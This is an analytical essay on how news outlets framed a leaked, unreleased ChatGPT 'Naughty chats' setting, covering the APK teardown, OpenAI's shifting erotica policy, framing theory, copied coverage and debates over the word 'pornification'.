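# How the press framed ChatGPT's leaked "Naughty chats" setting as pornification and AI companionship

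## What was found in the ChatGPT app

"Naughty chats" was the label of an unreleased setting in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The technology news site Android Authority found a short description of the setting in the app's code and made the label public on 26 February 2026 in *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification* (2026). Reporters tied the setting to "adult mode", the usual name for OpenAI's plan, announced in October 2025, to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults who had verified their age. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reported on 9 March that adult mode was delayed. OpenAI dropped the erotica plan later that month, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

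Coverage of the find relied on two frames. A frame is a reporter's choice of what to treat as the problem, who or what caused it, how bad it is and what should happen next. One frame was "pornification", the spread of pornography, or of its style and business methods, into an ordinary product. The other was companionship, which presented ChatGPT as a friend or romantic partner. Both were based on three short lines of interface text and OpenAI's public statements from the previous two years.

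### How an APK teardown works

An Android app is installed from a file called an APK (Android package). The file is a compressed archive that anyone with a copy can unpack like a ZIP folder. It contains the compiled program, its images, a list of the permissions it needs and the text it can display. An APK teardown is a search of these contents for features that nobody has switched on yet. AndroidSage's *ChatGPT Gets AMOLED Theme, New Features in Latest Beta Update (APK Breakdown)* (2025), a teardown of an earlier ChatGPT version, describes the method similarly, as looking through an app's code and resources for hidden features and coming changes.

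The most useful part for a reporter is usually the text. Developers usually keep the words that appear in an app in a list separate from the program, so that translators can work on them and the app can show each user the right language. Each label or message in the list is called a string. The reporter uses a decoding tool to make the lists from the new version and an older one readable, then has software compare them line by line. The software removes matching lines and marks those found only in the newer version with a plus sign.

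Android Authority printed the Naughty chats strings with plus signs in front, which mark them as additions in version 1.2026.055. The version number appears to encode the year and the day of the year. If so, OpenAI built that version on 24 February, two days before the article was published. OpenAI drew no attention to the setting. APKMirror, a public archive of Android installation files, has a page titled *What's new in ChatGPT 1.2026.055*, where the entire change note is "Minor Fixes and Improvements", carried over from version 1.2025.343.

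Companies have practical reasons to ship text for features that users cannot reach. An update has to pass through an app store and then be installed on each phone, whereas a company can turn on a feature from its own servers at once. Developers therefore often ship dormant code first and activate it later, perhaps for staff, then for a small test group or a single country. Translators also need the wording early, and programmers prefer to merge unfinished work into the main version in small pieces because one large merge at the end is riskier. The company can also easily abandon a feature if a test disappoints or managers change their minds. It leaves the feature off, and the text stays in the file until someone deletes it.

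A string is good evidence that somebody at the company was working on a feature, but much weaker evidence that the company will launch it. How much weaker depends on what else researchers find. In 2025 the researcher Tibor Blaho found traces of direct messages and shared "Calpico Rooms" in two successive test versions of ChatGPT, and Particle.news' *ChatGPT Android Beta Points to Built-In DMs and Group Chats* lists an icon and early screenshots among the finds. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Android Code Hints at Incoming AI Video Generation* summarises a later Android Authority teardown that found the finished-sounding line "Video in ChatGPT is here". It adds that such user-facing text often appears close to release, though nobody had confirmed a date. Naughty chats also had polished user-facing text, but Android Authority presented only three lines of it, from one version. A day later, TechBriefly's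 *OpenAI to launch adult-themed ChatGPT feature Naughty Chats* (2026) reported that users could not yet activate the setting.

### What the strings state and what they leave out

The label, "Naughty chats", hints at sex without naming it. The description under it is more exact. The setting "lets ChatGPT use spicier, adult-themed language, when you ask", and it is "Available to users 18+ only". That makes it a permission and concerns how ChatGPT writes. The words "when you ask" most naturally mean that turning the setting on would not by itself make ChatGPT flirt or swear; the user would still have to request it in the conversation. (One could also read them as referring to the act of turning the setting on, but then they would add nothing.)

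The remaining string is more general. According to it, "some settings require age verification" to keep ChatGPT "appropriate for everyone". It does not mention Naughty chats and could apply to other settings too, but Naughty chats was very likely one of them, given its 18+ limit. The string also does not specify a verification method. Android Authority guessed that OpenAI would use its age prediction system, which estimates from account data and behaviour whether a user is under 18, and that adults misclassified as minors would verify their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company. The article acknowledged that it had "no direct clues" to this.

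The strings contain nothing about images, voice, video or a release date. They also contain nothing about memory, the function that lets ChatGPT carry details about a user from one conversation to the next, or about relationships or personas, meaning characters with a name and a temperament. The words "erotica", "pornography" and "adult mode" do not appear either, so the link to OpenAI's announced plan was a plausible inference.

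These gaps do not prove much about OpenAI's intentions, since a settings screen has room for only a sentence or two and a company planning erotic images might well have described them elsewhere or later. But anyone who reported that Naughty chats would bring pictures or a virtual girlfriend needed another source. Android Authority claimed slightly more than its evidence supported when it wrote that the toggle would remove "language and behavioral guardrails", since the strings cover only language.

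There is also the matter of "spicier". It is a comparative, and its meaning depends on what ChatGPT was already allowed to write.

### From a ban to a "grown-up mode"

An early version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* broadly prohibited "Adult content, adult industries, and dating apps", listing them with malware and fraud as disallowed uses. OpenAI revised the policies in January 2024, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025). By that spring, the rule covered tools unsuitable for minors, including "Sexually explicit or suggestive content", as quoted in SFist's *Sure enough OpenAI is considering getting into the porn racket* (2024).

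The first public sign of a change came on 8 May 2024, when OpenAI released a draft of its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists the rule "Don't respond with NSFW (not safe for work) content", and Quartz reported that the draft counted erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity as NSFW. But in a comment beside the rule, OpenAI said it was looking into whether it could "responsibly provide" such content in settings appropriate to the user's age. The Verge Today described the broader idea as letting companies and users "toggle" how "spicy" a model could get. Both words fit the 2026 setting, which Android Authority also called a "toggle".

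Reporters immediately asked whether this meant pornography, and OpenAI's answers differed slightly. A spokesperson told Quartz that the company had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". Joanne Jang, who helped write the Model Spec, told the American broadcaster NPR that OpenAI was not currently trying to make AI porn, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica* (2024). When NPR asked whether users might one day generate it, Jang replied, "Depends on your definition of porn", but ruled out deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company wanted to allow text erotica and gore for personal use in most cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wants to enable NSFW stuff like text erotica* (2024). The dispute over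 what to call this material therefore began about two years before the Naughty chats headline.

According to TechYes, Altman publicly agreed with calls for a "grown-up mode" in December 2024. The phrase entered OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) in the revision of 12 February 2025, where OpenAI noted in a comment that many users and developers had supported such a mode and that it was still exploring how to offer one. The same revision changed the relevant rule to "Don't respond with erotica or gore", with exceptions for scientific, historical, news, creative and other fitting contexts.

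Journalists' accounts differed from the text, or at least simplified it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'* repeated a report from the technology site Ars Technica that the revision allowed erotica and gore in "appropriate contexts". That is half right, because the exceptions include creative work, which seems to allow a good deal of fiction. But OpenAI classed an explicit story as a violation in its example of a user who wants "a steamy story about two people having sex in a train".

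The same train story appears in three versions of the document and is the best available measure of how far the rules had moved. In May 2024 the model answer was a flat refusal. In February 2025 OpenAI accepted either a refusal or a story that stayed non-explicit. By the version of 27 October 2025 the example no longer included the refusal. In the approved answer, the model declined to be sexually explicit but offered a story that was "non-graphic but still steamy". Going by that last version, ChatGPT could already write mild sexual fiction for anyone who asked, so "spicier" had to mean something beyond it. It might have meant fully explicit scenes, or coarser words and bolder innuendo, and the strings do not show which.

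### Altman's post of 14 October 2025

Two events in the summer of 2025 shaped Altman's announcement. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they had lost what they regarded as a friend or romantic partner. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports almost six thousand signatures on one petition to keep GPT-4o, which OpenAI eventually restored. Meanwhile, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide were suing the company over the chatbot's part in the death, and OpenAI had tightened ChatGPT's restrictions.

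404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* reproduces the opening of Altman's post on X, which said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. Altman wrote that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. The company had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax the restrictions "in most cases", Altman said, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). Altman did not explain how OpenAI had done this, and went on to make two promises.

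Altman promised that a new version of ChatGPT, due "in a few weeks", would behave "more like what people liked about 4o". Malwarebytes' *NSFW ChatGPT?* (2025) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT would respond in a very human-like way, use a lot of emoji or "act like a friend" for those who wanted that. He added that this was "not because we are usage-maxxing", meaning that the change was not intended to keep people in the app for longer.

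OpenAI promised that in December, once it had extended its age checks, ChatGPT would allow more, "like erotica for verified adults", under the principle "treat adult users like adults". In a separate post, Altman said that users "won't get it unless you ask for it". PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) took this as a hint of some opt-in. Android Authority noticed the same condition in the phrase "when you ask" in the February strings.

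Altman's two promises differed in date and audience. He attached the age condition to erotica, while the friendlier personality was for anyone who wanted it. The erotica promise didn't mention friendship, but the two promises appeared a few sentences apart in one short post. A reader could easily combine them into a chatbot that acts like a friend and also talks about sex, which is close to a romantic companion. The Naughty chats strings match only the erotica promise. The pornification frame grew from that promise alone, but the companionship frame also depends on the personality promise.

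Experts disagreed on whether to group erotic content with romantic relationships with AI. Amanda Askell, who works on the character and ethics of AI models at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that it was unfortunate that "people often conflate AI erotica and AI romantic relationships", and found the relationships more worrying. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* quotes the comment. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that erotic content falls under the same "bucket of emotional engagement" as the relationships people form with models. Ji may well be right about how people use chatbots, but the setting itself was for language, not romance.

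Altman wrote on X, in remarks that Nolan quotes, that the mention of erotica had drawn "much more" attention than expected and that it was "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". Nobody outside the company knew what "erotica" covered. heise's *Adult Mode* said that it could mean a little flirting or full sexting, and that the verification method was equally unclear.

### From the December promise to the February find

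Thirteen days after the announcement, the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still prohibited models from generating erotica outside the excepted contexts. But the rule was now at what OpenAI calls the "system" level, where OpenAI can override it but developers and users cannot. OpenAI gives the user's age as one reason to vary such rules. An adults-only setting would fit this arrangement, because OpenAI could lift the rule for verified adults and keep it for everyone else. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's engineers meant Naughty chats to work this way.

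OpenAI did not introduce erotica in ChatGPT in December 2025. On December 11, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told reporters to expect adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. Peters (2025) reported in *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026* that the company wanted to improve its age prediction first. A week later, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec and announced the change in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

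When the strings surfaced on 26 February, about a month of the promised quarter remained, so a launch looked near. An adults-only setting for spicier language was also roughly what an observer would have expected to find. Android Authority told its readers that they probably would not have to wait long to learn more, but cautioned that a teardown works from unfinished code and that "such predicted features may not make it to a public release".

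## How the headline was built and how other outlets changed it

Android Authority put its own headline, subtitle, bulleted summary and a paragraph about people who treat chatbots as friends before the strings. Robert Entman, a scholar of communication and politics, gives a useful way to analyse these in *Framing* (1993). He describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. He also names four parts of a frame: problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy. In his example, American journalists during the Cold War presented certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not contain all four parts, and one sentence can contain several.

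Writers also frame a story by what they leave out. Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72 per cent chose one programme when the researchers described it as saving 200 people, but only 22 per cent chose it when they described it as letting 400 die.

Those two descriptions are equivalent. But the headline's "pornification" goes beyond "spicier, adult-themed language" because it contains a prediction and a verdict that nobody could work out from the strings.

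### The four parts in Android Authority's article

Android Authority's headline presents the problem as ChatGPT becoming pornographic, but its opening paragraph describes a different one, that people use AI "for their emotional needs" and treat ChatGPT as "their friend or worse, a romantic partner". The outlet joined the two with a pun, writing that OpenAI seemed to want ChatGPT to be "more than just friends" with its users. The strings come shortly afterwards, so a setting for language looks to readers like the next stage of a relationship. Only the pun makes that link, and the article gives no evidence for it.

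The article presents OpenAI, and Altman in particular, as the cause. Its subtitle begins "Following Sam Altman's vision", and the text describes what "the company wants". It describes users as people who already lean on chatbots and will get up to "shenanigans" with the new setting. It doesn't mention that OpenAI had noted in its Model Spec a year earlier that many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode". With that detail, OpenAI would still be responsible for its decision but would look more like it was granting a request.

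Most of the moral judgement is in the words "or worse", which rank a romance with a chatbot below a friendship with one. Android Authority gave no reason for this ranking. Many readers probably share it, so it may have needed no argument. Entman observed that even a single mention in an obscure part of a text can be highly salient if it fits what the reader already believes.

The article ends with a joke about misuse: "surely this feature won't be misused, right? RIGHT?" The irony shows that the writer expected misuse, but the joke doesn't make clear who would misuse the feature or how. It could mean teenagers getting past the age check, adults writing abusive material about real people, or users coaxing ChatGPT into something embarrassing for a screenshot.

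Android Authority did not propose a remedy, such as OpenAI dropping the setting or regulators stepping in. It described the age limit simply as part of OpenAI's design. Although the article was a warning, it ended by promising to keep readers "updated about its public rollout".

The missing remedy suggests that Android Authority was being playful, not campaigning. Its later headlines support this reading. On 9 March it announced bad news for "ChatGPT's horniest users", this time joking about the people who wanted the feature. Its next headline, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), appeared on 26 March and was plainer. Neither headline contains "pornification".

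### The headline set beside the body

Android Authority's February article uses the word "pornification" only once, in the headline, and neither defines it nor argues for it. The wording gets stronger from the bottom of the page to the top, from "spicier, adult-themed language" in the strings to "adult-themed language and erotica" in the subtitle and "pornification" in the headline. "Erotica" had a source, since Altman had used the word in October 2025.

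The body of the article contains facts that weaken the headline. Android Authority said that the setting was for adults, that ChatGPT would use such language only on request, and that the feature might never reach the public. Entman distinguished between including "scattered oppositional facts" and challenging a dominant frame. He argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still leave most of their audience with a one-sided picture. Android Authority's warning that the feature might not be released comes last on the page, in what looks like a standard notice for teardowns. Higher up, the outlet wrote without hedging that the setting "will remove" guardrails and "will be available" to adults.

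"First step" is chronologically wrong, because OpenAI had been publicly exploring adult content since May 2024 and in October 2025 had promised erotica. When OpenAI made that promise, Malwarebytes wrote that "This isn't a sudden pivot", and Fortune (2025) called the shift "not entirely new".

Android Authority described the October promise further down in its article, which undercuts the headline, but it left out the first-quarter target for adult mode that Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* had reported. With that date included, the strings would have looked like work on a known project that was roughly on schedule.

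On a kinder reading, "first step" meant the first piece of the plan to appear in the app. That is easier to defend, though the age prediction tool, which adult mode depended on and OpenAI had already released, arguably came earlier. "Step" also implies that more steps will follow. Exactly four weeks later, Android Authority reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The outlet could not have known this in February, but the "is" in its headline left no room for that possibility, which its own notice had acknowledged.

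The claim that the toggle would remove "behavioral" guardrails as well as language ones is harder to judge. Guardrails are the limits a company builds into a model, and the claim depends on what counts as behaviour in a program that mostly writes. If refusing to write a sex scene counts, the claim is true, but the word "behavioral" is then redundant.

Nothing in the strings supports the word "behavioral" if it means how ChatGPT treats the user. A reader who had just read about romantic partners would probably have taken it in this wider sense.

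### What the copies kept and changed

Other sites picked up the story within two days. Çıtak (2026), in *ChatGPT's adult mode to be called "Naughty Chats"*, covered it for the technology site Dataconomy on 27 February. TechBriefly published its version the same day, as did an AI news site with gentic.news' *ChatGPT's Android App Hints at Future 'Naughty Chats' Feature* (2026), an article that carries the label "AI-Generated". On 28 February the Taiwanese technology site King of Computer followed in English with Claire (2026), in *Want to chat with ChatGPT about more "playful" topics?*

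| Version | Kept | Dropped | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çıtak, Dataconomy, 27 February | The "spicier" wording, the 18+ limit, credit to Android Authority | "Pornification", the romantic partner, the joke, the warning that the feature might never launch | "Disabled by default", "explicit user consent", a compulsory selfie check, a comparison with competitors |
| TechBriefly, 27 February | The same wording, limit and credit | The same four items | Code that "confirms" mandatory age verification, criticism of rival platforms, a parent company for Android Authority |
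| gentic.news, 27 February | The label and the 18+ limit | "Pornification", from the headline and summary | A "potential strategic expansion" by OpenAI |
| Claire, King of Computer, 28 February | All three strings, the opening about perfume and partners, the worry about misuse | Android Authority's name, "pornification", "or worse", "behavioral", the warning about launch | A public wish by OpenAI for deeper relationships, "flirtatious" chat modes, ethical and legal questions |

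These four sites did not adopt the word "pornification". Entman cited the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a frame can exert great power once it is encoded in a widely accepted term, such as "affirmative action", because anyone who uses another term risks losing credibility. The sites kept OpenAI's own label, "Naughty chats", which is also suggestive, but reporters can repeat it without taking a position because it is the setting's name in the app.

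The copies were more sober in tone but no more accurate. Çıtak removed the jokes and the moral judgement but presented several guesses as facts. The headline, for example, presents the inferred link to adult mode as settled. Dataconomy's subtitle calls the setting "strictly opt-in and disabled by default", which reads like a product announcement. Being off by default is plausible for an adults-only toggle, but the strings do not mention it.

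The age check changed most. Android Authority had only guessed at the method, and had mentioned a selfie only for adults misjudged as minors. Çıtak wrote that users without adult status "must submit a selfie via Persona", and that this process "is required to access the adult-themed features". TechBriefly's claim that the code confirms mandatory verification is closer to the evidence, since one string mentions age verification. Claire still presented the method as a guess, but called it "widely speculated" when the guess came from one outlet.

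Other coverage also made Altman's October remark that users would get erotica only if they asked for it sound recent. Çıtak wrote that Altman had "confirmed" the point, which sounds like a response to the leak. TechBriefly wrote that "OpenAI stated" it, then added that the approach "aligns with" Altman's 2025 comments, which it quoted. OpenAI had made no announcement about the setting, so TechBriefly seems to have presented one remark as two that agreed.

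TechBriefly probably based its story on a PCMag report about Android Authority's find. The best clue is TechBriefly's final paragraph, which credits Android Authority and then says that "the publication's parent company, Ziff Davis" sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in April 2025. The next sentence names Ziff Davis as the parent company of PCMag, another technology site. Taken literally, this would mean that Ziff Davis also owns Android Authority. More likely, TechBriefly carried over the notice in which PCMag discloses its owner's lawsuit.

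The wording supports this explanation. Çıtak and TechBriefly both used the phrases "erotica-friendly mode" and "teen experience", which do not appear in Android Authority's article. Çıtak also credited Android Authority with noting that there was "currently no way to activate the feature", but the outlet did not write that. Both probably relied on the same intermediate report, though they named only Android Authority.

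Claire stayed much closer to the original, even keeping the remark about choosing perfume, but wrote only that "someone discovered" the strings. Some of the changes are improvements. Claire left out "behavioral" and wrote that ChatGPT would lift some of its "language restrictions", which is what the strings support. It changed "or worse" to "going further", which presented the romantic partner as a matter of degree. It also turned the joke about misuse into a serious question, alongside others about the effect on human relationships and how platforms should set up safety mechanisms. The safety question is the closest any version comes to Entman's remedy.

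Claire was less careful about OpenAI's motives. Android Authority had written, vaguely, that OpenAI had "shown interest in leaning into this equation". Claire wrote that the company had "stated publicly" that it hoped ChatGPT would build deeper relationships with users, but cited no such statement. The closest match is Altman's October promise that ChatGPT could act like a friend, which he limited to people who wanted it. Claire's version strengthened the companionship frame and dropped the pornification frame. King of Computer lists the page as updated on 5 August 2026, more than four months after OpenAI shelved the plan, but still tells readers that it "shouldn't be too long" before they see the feature.

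The machine-written version is the most cautious of the four, at least in its headline and summary, which use the verbs "hints" and "suggesting" and both include the word "potential". But it exaggerates the scale of the change. The article, which the site lists as a five-minute read, presents a label and two sentences of interface text as a sign of a possible "strategic expansion into less restricted conversational AI".

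### What headlines do to readers

A headline matters most to the many people who read nothing else. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020, and found that users had passed on around 75 per cent of forwarded links without clicking on them first. Users did this more often with politically extreme content, so the figure for an article about an app's code may well be lower. Anyone who saw only Android Authority's headline learned that ChatGPT had a "Naughty chats" toggle and was on its way to pornification, but not that the toggle was unreleased or that it concerned language.

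Opening the article helps, but less than one might expect. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested what happens when a headline stresses a side issue. 5election's *HOW HEADLINES CHANGE THE WAY WE THINK ?* (2015), a repost of a New Yorker article by Maria Konnikova, describes the design. Students at the University of Western Australia each read two factual articles and two opinion pieces. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 per cent over the past year after falling by ten per cent over a decade. Its headline was either "Downward trend in burglary rate", which matched the main point, or "Number of burglaries going up", which was true but misleading. One opinion piece set a citizen's worries about genetically modified food against a scientist's view, and its headline took one side or the other. A surprise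 quiz then tested what the students remembered and inferred.

Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes an experiment with 51 participants. On the factual articles, those who saw the misleading headline scored 46 per cent on average, against 58 per cent for the others. The misleading headline did not impair their inferences, however. According to Konnikova, students predicted a falling crime rate whichever headline they had seen.

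The opinion pieces produced the reverse pattern. Headlines didn't affect memory, but students who had read the alarming headline predicted far higher public-health costs from modified food than the evidence warranted. Konnikova suggests that people notice a blatant mismatch and correct for it, but a subtle slant still influences them.

A sample of 51 students is small, but *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* (Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane, 2022) reports two larger experiments that included exaggerated headlines, a closer match to "pornification". In the first, 629 American adults saw a headline about white wine and skin cancer, either alone or with the article, and answered three questions testing whether they recognised the article's facts. With an accurate headline, people who also read the article got an average of 0.73 more answers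 right than those who saw only the headline. With the exaggerated headline "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", reading the article made practically no difference.

The researchers preregistered the second experiment, which had 1,674 participants and used three other news stories. This time reading the article raised scores overall. But among those who read it in full, an exaggerated headline still lowered scores by 0.19 of a point out of three on recognition and 0.17 on comprehension, the ability to apply the facts to a new case. That is about one more wrong answer for every five or six readers. The type of headline did not change how much at risk people felt in either experiment. Engaging News Project likewise notes that effects on attitudes depend heavily on the issue, and that earlier research found little effect on beliefs about genetic determinism.

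None of these experiments involved chatbots or sex, so applying them to Naughty chats takes some guesswork. Android Authority's article is a news report with an opinion in its first paragraph. For the news part, readers could use the strings in the article to correct the headline, much as the students corrected for the burglary headline. They probably remembered fewer of the duller details, such as "when you ask" and the warning about release. "Or worse" and "more than just friends" are harder to correct because nothing else in the article gives readers a reason to doubt them. These phrases may have shaped what people concluded about OpenAI's intentions more than the headline did.

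The comparison is limited, because the researchers could mark answers about burglary or wine as right or wrong. "Pornification" is partly a value judgement, so a reader who agreed with it could not be marked wrong in the same way. The results on perceived risk also don't suggest that a lurid headline makes people more afraid, although those questions were about readers' own health, not their view of a company.

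Headlines can also affect what people look up next. In *The Power of Framing*, Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) had participants enter search queries and choose among headlines filtered by frame. Headlines about conflict or strategy weakened the link between what people had chosen and what they searched for afterwards, and headlines about single events led to more concrete queries than headlines about broad themes. The effect of a frame on later searches was modest and soon declined. A person who searched for "ChatGPT porn" after reading Android Authority would have been looking for something the strings do not mention. Çıtak's headline, however, included "adult mode", the term that led to OpenAI's actual plans.

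## What "pornification" means and whether it fits

Android Authority did not define "pornification", a word that had appeared in books and journals for about twenty years. Writers have used it for at least three changes: more sexual content, a pornographic style in ordinary products, and dependence on the sex industry's ways of making money. Whether it fits Naughty chats depends on which of these a reader has in mind, and some scholars doubt that the word is very useful.

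### How the word came into use

The term "pornographication" came before "pornification". In 1996 the media scholar Brian McNair wrote of the "pornographication of the mainstream", meaning that the imagery of pornography had become commonplace in art and popular culture. In *Sexed up*, a survey of research on sexualised culture, Attwood (2006) explains that McNair distinguished this from the growth of the "pornosphere", where pornography itself circulates. For example, a perfume advertisement that copies a pose from a sex film is pornographication, while a new website full of sex films adds to the pornosphere.

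McNair mostly approved of the change. *Striptease Culture* (2002) described it as capitalism's response to a popular demand to take part in talk about sex, and as a progressive force for sexual minorities. *Porno? Chic!* (2013) examines why the societies with the most liberal sexual culture are also those in which women and gay people have gained the most rights. The two may well go together, but wealth or secular law could have produced both.

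The American journalist Pamela Paul was far more worried. Her book *Pornified* (2005) is about what easy access to pornography does to Americans. Its subtitle is "How Pornography Is Transforming Our Lives, Our Relationships, and Our Families", though some versions have "Damaging" instead of "Transforming". Android Authority's headline is closest to Paul's usage, since both imply that something healthy is going bad.

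Two years later the Finnish scholars Susanna Paasonen, Kaarina Nikunen and Laura Saarenmaa edited *Pornification*, an academic collection on sex in the media. In *Porn Star as Brand*, Nikunen and Paasonen (2007) define the word as both the "expansion and success of the porn industry" and play with hard-core imagery in fashion, advertising and other popular culture. They express no nostalgia for "bygone days of chastity". Their example is Rakel Liekki, a porn performer who became a television host and national celebrity. On a late-night cable show, Liekki and a male partner taught sexual techniques on a flowered bedcover, with a houseplant and fluffy toys nearby. In this case pornography borrowed the look of lifestyle television, so the influence ran in both directions.

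### The dispute over the word

By 2010 the word had spread well beyond universities. In *Pornographication*, Smith (2010) reports that a Google search returned 28,700 hits for "pornification" and 7,450 for "pornographication". People had announced the pornification of teen life, politics and Britain. Many of the pages were Christian, and others came from feminists, activists, newspapers and bloggers on the left and right.

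Smith argues that the usefulness of "pornification" "may well have been exceeded", because people use it both to describe a change and to explain it, and so lose sight of the particular history of whatever they are discussing. She also objects that the word is so tied to concern and regulation that it limits which explanations people will consider. Naughty chats illustrates the problem. OpenAI might have planned the setting because users asked for it, because a competitor had something similar or because the company needed money, and "pornification" doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

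Attwood thinks both McNair and feminist critics simplify what is happening. In her view, McNair was too quick to see democracy in the new openness and overlooked how it also makes people's sexual lives easier to regulate. She also finds feminist critics too quick to dismiss every new development as the "same old story" of sexism.

"Pornography" is itself a loaded word. *Pandemic Porn*, an essay on pornography during the Covid pandemic, treats it as a "thick concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's name for a term that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, because calling an act cruel also condemns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pornography and Censorship* gives one definition of this kind, in which pornography is sexually explicit material that aims to arouse and is also bad in some particular way. A writer who uses the word in that sense should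 explain what is bad about the material, which Android Authority did not do.

Critics of pornography can reply that they have given such an account many times. Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon, the best-known feminist opponents of pornography in the 1980s, argued that men use it to exercise power over women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex Markets*, MacKinnon wrote that her argument was "not about right and wrong". The sociologist Gail Dines continues this line by studying pornography as an industry with products and markets. When Attwood and Smith launched the journal *Porn Studies*, Dines complained that its editors were cheerleaders for that industry.

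These critics have had trouble with definitions too. According to Alliston, in *Pornography*, the anthropologist Gayle Rubin called the definition that Dworkin and MacKinnon promoted "circular, vague, arbitrary, and inconsistent", though Rubin did not offer a better one. Tyler and Quek (2016), who share the critics' position, agree in *Conceptualizing Pornographication* that "pornographication" is unclear. In academic texts and Australian newspapers, they found that writers often confuse it with sexualisation in general. Smith would largely drop the word, but Tyler and Quek want to define it more precisely, because loose usage hides the pornography industry's role and draws attention away from possible harm to adult women. Android Authority's article is an example of this loose usage, since it mentions neither the industry nor women.

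### Testing the setting against each meaning

The "Naughty chats" setting comes closest to the plainest meaning of "pornification", which is more sexual content. If OpenAI had released it, ChatGPT would presumably have produced more explicit content than the steamy but non-graphic stories its rules already allowed.

People were also using chatbots for sex long before the setting appeared. In 2024 the Washington Post analysed conversations from WildChat, a research collection of chats with bots that ran on OpenAI's models, and found that over 7 per cent concerned sex. OpenAI's rules were stricter then than they later became. The share among ordinary ChatGPT users could well be lower, because WildChat's researchers gave free access, with no account needed, to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded, and those people may have typed things they would not have typed under their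 own names. A conversation about sex is also not necessarily erotica, and the bot may have refused some requests.

Even so, the figure makes it hard to argue that sexual use of ChatGPT's technology would have begun in 2026. 404 Media likewise reported that people act out erotic scenes with Claude, Gemini and Grok whether or not the companies' terms allow it. OpenAI's permission would have been new, and it would probably have made the answers more explicit and dependable. A user who works around the rules has to coax the chatbot and may get a refusal halfway through a scene.

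The evidence for a pornographic style is thinner. Style in this sense would affect people who had not asked for sex, as a suggestive billboard does. The strings describe language that ChatGPT uses "when you ask", so people using it for other things would not have noticed a change. The best evidence is the label, though it is only one label on a settings page. McRobbie (2004) wrote in *The rise and rise of porn chic* that soft-core pornography had lost its connotations of shame and now sat comfortably with advertising and branding. Attwood describes a playful, knowing tone that popular culture uses to present sex as fun. "Naughty chats" has that tone, unlike a plainer label such as "Allow sexual content".

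A Finnish comparison may help explain why the press used so strong a word for such a mild feature. Paasonen (2009), in *Healthy Sex and Pop Porn*, found it striking that soft-core hints in Finnish advertising had caused more dismay than easier access to hard-core pornography. Everyone sees the advertisements, including people who would never go looking for hard-core material. ChatGPT is similarly familiar, and many people use it at work or school. Explicit chatbots already existed elsewhere, but readers who never visited those sites had less reason to care about them.

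The business meaning fits worst. Axios describes how adult companies were early adopters of electronic payment, and how adult performers sold subscriptions well before HBO and Paramount did. Borrowing these methods is too broad a test, because every streaming service would meet it, as would ChatGPT, which sold subscriptions long before Naughty chats. It is more useful to call a company pornified in the business sense only if it relies on sexual material for a good part of its income and designs its product accordingly. The strings contain no price or mention of a paid plan. Commentators suspected a revenue motive, but that would not show that OpenAI relies on sexual material for its income.

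### Smut, pornography and the text-only limit

In March 2026 an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the planned chats were "smut rather than pornography", according to Tangermann in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that users could have lewd conversations, but only in writing. Weatherbed (2026), in The Verge's *OpenAI's adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic*, described the text-only limit as the plan "at launch", which left later additions open.

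The distinction is weak as a matter of definition. "Pornography" comes from the Greek for writing about prostitutes, and if it is defined neutrally as sexually explicit material meant to arouse, an explicit story qualifies as easily as a film. The philosophers Nguyen and Williams define porn by how people use it. In their account of phrases such as "food porn", people use a representation as porn when they engage with it mainly for a gratifying reaction, without the usual burdens and consequences of the real thing. On that view, a ChatGPT story could be porn for someone who reads it for arousal but not for a novelist who reads it as research.

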